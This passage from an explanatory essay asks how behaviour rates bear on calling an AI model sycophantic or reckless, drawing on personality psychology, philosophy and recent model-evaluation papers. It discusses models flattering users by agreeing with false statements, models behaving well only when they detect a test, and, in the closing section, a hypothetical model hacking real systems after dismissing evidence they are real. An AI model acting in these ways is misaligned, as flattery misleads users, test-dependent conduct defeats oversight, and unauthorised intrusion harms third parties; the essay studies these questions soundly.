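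For A and B, the right threshold depends on what the false statements are about. Agreeing that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon does little harm. If the statements were about doses of medicine, a threshold of 1% might be sensible, and both models would be far above it. Even A's 2% rate on its ordinary prompts would exceed it.

### Traits without a cut-off

The psychologist William Fleeson proposed in 2001 that a personality trait is a whole distribution of behaviour. He had people report how they were acting several times a day for a couple of weeks. A typical person acted very extraverted at some times and very introverted at others, but each person's average stayed much the same from week to week. On this view, asking whether someone is *really* an extravert is a bit like asking whether a town is really rainy, in that one can describe the pattern fully without settling the question.

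If every answer either agrees or doesn't, models A and B have the same distribution of answers and differ only in how their chances of agreeing are distributed across prompts. A tester following Fleeson's proposal would therefore have to repeat each prompt or grade how flattering each answer was.

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, offers a way to use trait words without setting a sharp threshold. He treats having a personality trait as matching a *dispositional stereotype*, the cluster of dispositions that we associate with the trait. The stereotype of a hot-tempered person includes reacting angrily to minor provocations, cooling off slowly after a fight and becoming frustrated quickly. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, but the word fits better the more of them a person has and the more central they are. How close the match must be depends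 on the context, and Schwitzgebel leaves it to the judgement of whoever is using the word. He applies the same account to beliefs, and argues that in some in-between cases it is not quite right to say either that a person has the belief or that they lack it.

A and B both look like in-between cases. The stereotype of a sycophant presumably includes praising bad work and abandoning a correct answer under pressure, as well as agreeing with false statements. The 1,000 prompts test only for agreeing with false statements, so a model that scores 10.8% could match the rest of the stereotype closely or not at all.

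Schwitzgebel also allows for excuses. Joe may believe that there is beer in his fridge but say nothing because speaking would set off a bomb. His silence doesn't count against the belief, because it has an outside cause and we expect him to fit the stereotype once the bomb is gone. Whether to excuse a lapse depends on how widespread we can expect such lapses to be and how much they matter. Someone could call A honest despite its bad prompts because its lapses are confined to one subject, though they matter a good deal if that subject is people's jobs.

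The table applies each standard to the two models.

| Standard for being sycophantic | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees more often than not | No overall, yes on 100 prompts | No |
| Markedly above a coin toss | No overall, yes on 100 prompts | No |
| Markedly above random text | Yes | Yes |
| Above other models that average 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Above other models that average 30% | No | No |
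| Above 1%, where agreeing does grave harm | Yes | Yes |
| Distribution of chances, with no cut-off | 0.9 on a tenth of prompts, 0.02 on the rest | 0.108 on every prompt |
| Match with a stereotype | In between, with a serious weakness on some prompts | In between, mild but general |

Models A and B have the same mean rate, so any cut-off on that rate classifies them the same way. Changing the cut-off therefore can't settle how the two models differ.

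### Whether any rate is enough

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, draws on Aristotle to argue that behaviour alone can't settle what character a system has. Aristotle distinguished the virtuous person from the continent one, who does the right thing despite wanting to do otherwise. The two may act identically, but they differ in *hexis*, a stable disposition that shapes feeling as well as action. Zare argues that a chatbot's good answers might similarly come from a stable grasp of the relevant value, from cues that it is being tested or from a deceptive strategy.

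Character in this sense also requires a system to have internal variables that affect its own continued operation, a history that changes it, and a model of itself that ties this history to lasting values. Zare thinks current language models don't meet these requirements. If Zare is right, neither A nor B has a character, and a model that never agreed with a false statement wouldn't have one either.

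Zare proposes an experiment that would go beyond counting answers. Researchers would push a model's internal activity away from its usual state, sustain the pressure and then release it. They would check whether the model returned to appropriate behaviour in situations that didn't repeat the original prompt or reward cue. They would also need a control that behaved identically in ordinary tests for a different reason, such as a prompt instead of training. If both recovered equally well, the experiment would not distinguish them. Recovery wouldn't prove virtue in any case, because a vice can be just as stable.

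The argument is convincing about virtue but less so about sycophancy, because someone who flatters is a flatterer whether the motive is fear or greed. A wider choice of prompts also removes some of the ambiguity, since a model that behaves well only when it notices a test will have different chances of behaving well on prompts that don't look like tests. But two models could still match on every prompt anyone has tried and behave differently after further training or in some new situation. A developer has good reason to worry about that case, which can't be detected from rates.

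### A position on a scale

Measuring a tendency on a scale is another way to avoid a cut-off. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives each model a position θ on a scale such as risk aversion. More ability normally helps with a task, but a tendency can be too weak or too strong for it. One question in the paper offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. An overcautious model would take the $10, and a reckless one would gamble on the $500.

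Each question therefore has an *ideal band* of positions, from a lower edge l to an upper edge u. The chance of success is

P(success) = K × σ(s(θ − l)) × σ(s(u − θ))

Here σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The first σ lowers the chance when a model has too little of the tendency, and the second lowers it when the model has too much. The sides are steeper when s is larger, and K makes the chance exactly 1 in the middle of the band. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make the sides steeper for narrow bands, so that the chance stays near one half at the edges of those bands too. They set s = a + exp(1/r) − 1, where a is a basic slope and r is half the width of the band.

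In their illustration, the band for the gambling question runs from −3 to 1. With a basic slope of 1, the formula gives these chances:

| Position θ on risk aversion | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| −1 (middle of the band) | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 (upper edge) | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.04 |

The width of the band reflects how biased a model can be and still answer a question correctly. Suppose a model prefers red objects and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does.

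Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote roughly 250 easy questions for each of four tendencies: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and speaking beyond one's knowledge. GPT-4.1 assigned each question a band using written guidelines. The researchers then found the θ that best fit each model's right and wrong answers. They tested 12 models without a system prompt and with seven system prompts that pushed the tendency to levels from −3 to +3.

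Without a system prompt, the models differed a good deal. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk aversion, which is strongly risk-seeking, and Llama 3.3 scored 0.78. But system prompts easily shifted most models. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency, the correlation between the requested level and the measured one was at least 0.9. One exception was Nemo on introversion, where the correlation was 0.12. A measured position therefore usually describes the model under a given instruction, and the position without any instruction is only one of many.

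The researchers also tested whether tendencies help predict success on unrelated tasks. For each of 12 models, they trained a program to predict which questions the model would get right on six existing benchmarks, including law-school and civil-service exams. One version was given the abilities each question required, and the other was also given the tendencies it called for. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. On benchmarks left out of training, adding the tendencies raised the score by 0.019 on average and helped for 10 of the 12 models (p = 0.0068). On new questions from familiar benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

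The gain of 0.019 is small but probably real. The extra information described the questions, not the models' measured positions. The result therefore supports the idea that tasks require tendencies as well as abilities, but it is weaker evidence that a model has one stable θ across tasks.

A and B show when a single position, θ, would work. Suppose someone built a scale for sycophancy and counted contradicting a false statement as success. If all 1,000 prompts had the same band, a single θ would imply the same chance of success on every prompt, which fits B but not A. If A's 100 bad prompts required much more firmness than the others, one θ might fit A quite well. B would then be harder to fit, because it gives in equally often whether the prompt is tempting or not. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues acknowledge that two numbers per model might be better than one.

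### The model and the persona

If an instruction can move a model along the scale so easily, how much of the behaviour belongs to the model? Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) measured this in *EigenBench*. They had models judge one another's answers to everyday questions, mostly from the forum AskReddit, against a written list of values such as kindness. Each judge compared two answers without knowing which models had written them. The scores gave more weight to judges that scored well themselves, on the assumption that a kind model is a better judge of kindness.

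In one experiment, Chang and colleagues combined five models with five personas: neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in the 25 scores and the model for the other 21%. They conclude that models have meaningful dispositions that persist across prompts.

That seems right, but the 21% depends on how different the chosen personas are from one another. If the effects of model and persona simply add up, halving the differences between personas would cut their variance to a quarter and raise the model's share from 21% to about 52%, with the same five models. The scores are also averages over scenarios, so they can't distinguish a model like A from one like B.

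Taubenfeld and colleagues studied the advice that models give in single scenarios. They turned 155 statements from personality questionnaires into 2,262 dilemmas related to empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness or impulsiveness. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings. They asked 25 models for advice on each dilemma 20 times at a temperature of 1, and told the models to choose one of two actions. Ten people also chose between the two actions in each dilemma.

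Even where people were evenly divided, over 91% of a model's answers to the same dilemma favoured the same action, on average. (In twenty tosses of a fair coin, the more common side would come up about 59% of the time, on average.) Most of this advice therefore depended little on chance in sampling and much more on the dilemma. Where at least eight in ten people agreed, the larger models usually sided with them, whether people favoured the impulsive action or the cautious one. Even so, some of the best models went the other way in 15–20% of cases. In this respect the models resemble A more than B.

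Models' self-reports were a poor substitute for measuring their behavior. All 25 models placed themselves in the lower half of an impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time on dilemmas without a strong human consensus.

Some philosophers worry more about sensitivity to the prompt than about chance. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have robust dispositions to act, which they take to be necessary for beliefs and desires. They find some evidence that models do. Coding agents, for example, break a goal into steps, test their work and revise a plan that fails. But a small change in wording can make a model behave very differently, and Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They leave the question open.

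One of the two replies they suggest is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own goals, so the agent playing chess today has no interest in yesterday's poem. For Model A, this would mean that a minority of conversations contain a sycophant. A general claim about A could then describe little beyond how often each kind of agent appears.

The other reply is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind the varied behaviour. A might agree with users about their jobs but contradict them about geography because they care more about being right about their jobs than about the Great Wall. This can be tested by checking whether A also gives in on other subjects that users care about, such as their children or their novels. If A readily corrects people about those, its behaviour on the 100 prompts looks more like an isolated defect.

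### Reliable ability and reliable behaviour

Harding and Sharadin face a similar threshold problem for *abilities*. They hold, roughly, that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. They give no fixed number for "reliably", but the model has to succeed across a range of suitable questions, and more reliable success is stronger evidence that it has the ability.

One way to test whether a model is trying to do something is to change the prompt. If a model that answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "What is" becomes "What is the sum of". A model that says "57" because the user told it to give that answer to every question would fail the test, although its answer is correct.

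This standard doesn't transfer well to traits, partly because it ignores the occasions on which the model didn't try. A model that got 108 sums right and responded to another 892 with jokes could still count as able to add, though Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries only on a narrow range of questions. But we can't set aside B's 892 contradictions on the grounds that B wasn't trying to please anyone, because "sycophantic" describes how often a model tries to please.

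The standard also requires success in only *some* set of background conditions, which can include a helpful prompt. If a system prompt told A and B to agree with everything, both would probably do so reliably. That would show that they can flatter people, as nearly every chatbot can, but not that they have a trait, which has to appear in conditions that nobody chose in order to produce it.

### Four break-ins

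Suppose a company tests a model's hacking skills. The company tells the model that everything is a simulation, but a configuration mistake has given the model internet access. In four tests, the model breaks into real systems, each time discounting evidence that they are real and continuing with its task.

"Reckless" can describe an act or a character. The four incidents support calling the acts reckless, and they show that the model *can* act this way, much as one collapse shows that a steel bridge can break. They don't by themselves give a rate. Four incidents would be a rate of 10% in 40 similar tests, but 0.001% in 400,000. Break-ins are also more likely to be investigated than uneventful tests, so the four are not a random sample of the model's behavior.

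Four cases of behaviour this serious are plenty to justify a warning about running such tests with a live connection. A claim that the model is more reckless than others would need results from other models in the same situation. Being told that nothing is real is also a fairly good excuse, in Schwitzgebel's sense, for breaking into something, but it gets weaker as evidence to the contrary builds up.

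To find out whether the model is reckless, testers could safely recreate the situation many times and vary how strong the evidence is that the systems are real. They could then try very different tasks in which carelessness would hurt someone. If the model pressed on in most of them, it would be fair to call it reckless. If it pressed on only when the instructions mentioned a simulation, it would be more accurate to say that the model is too ready to believe it is in one.
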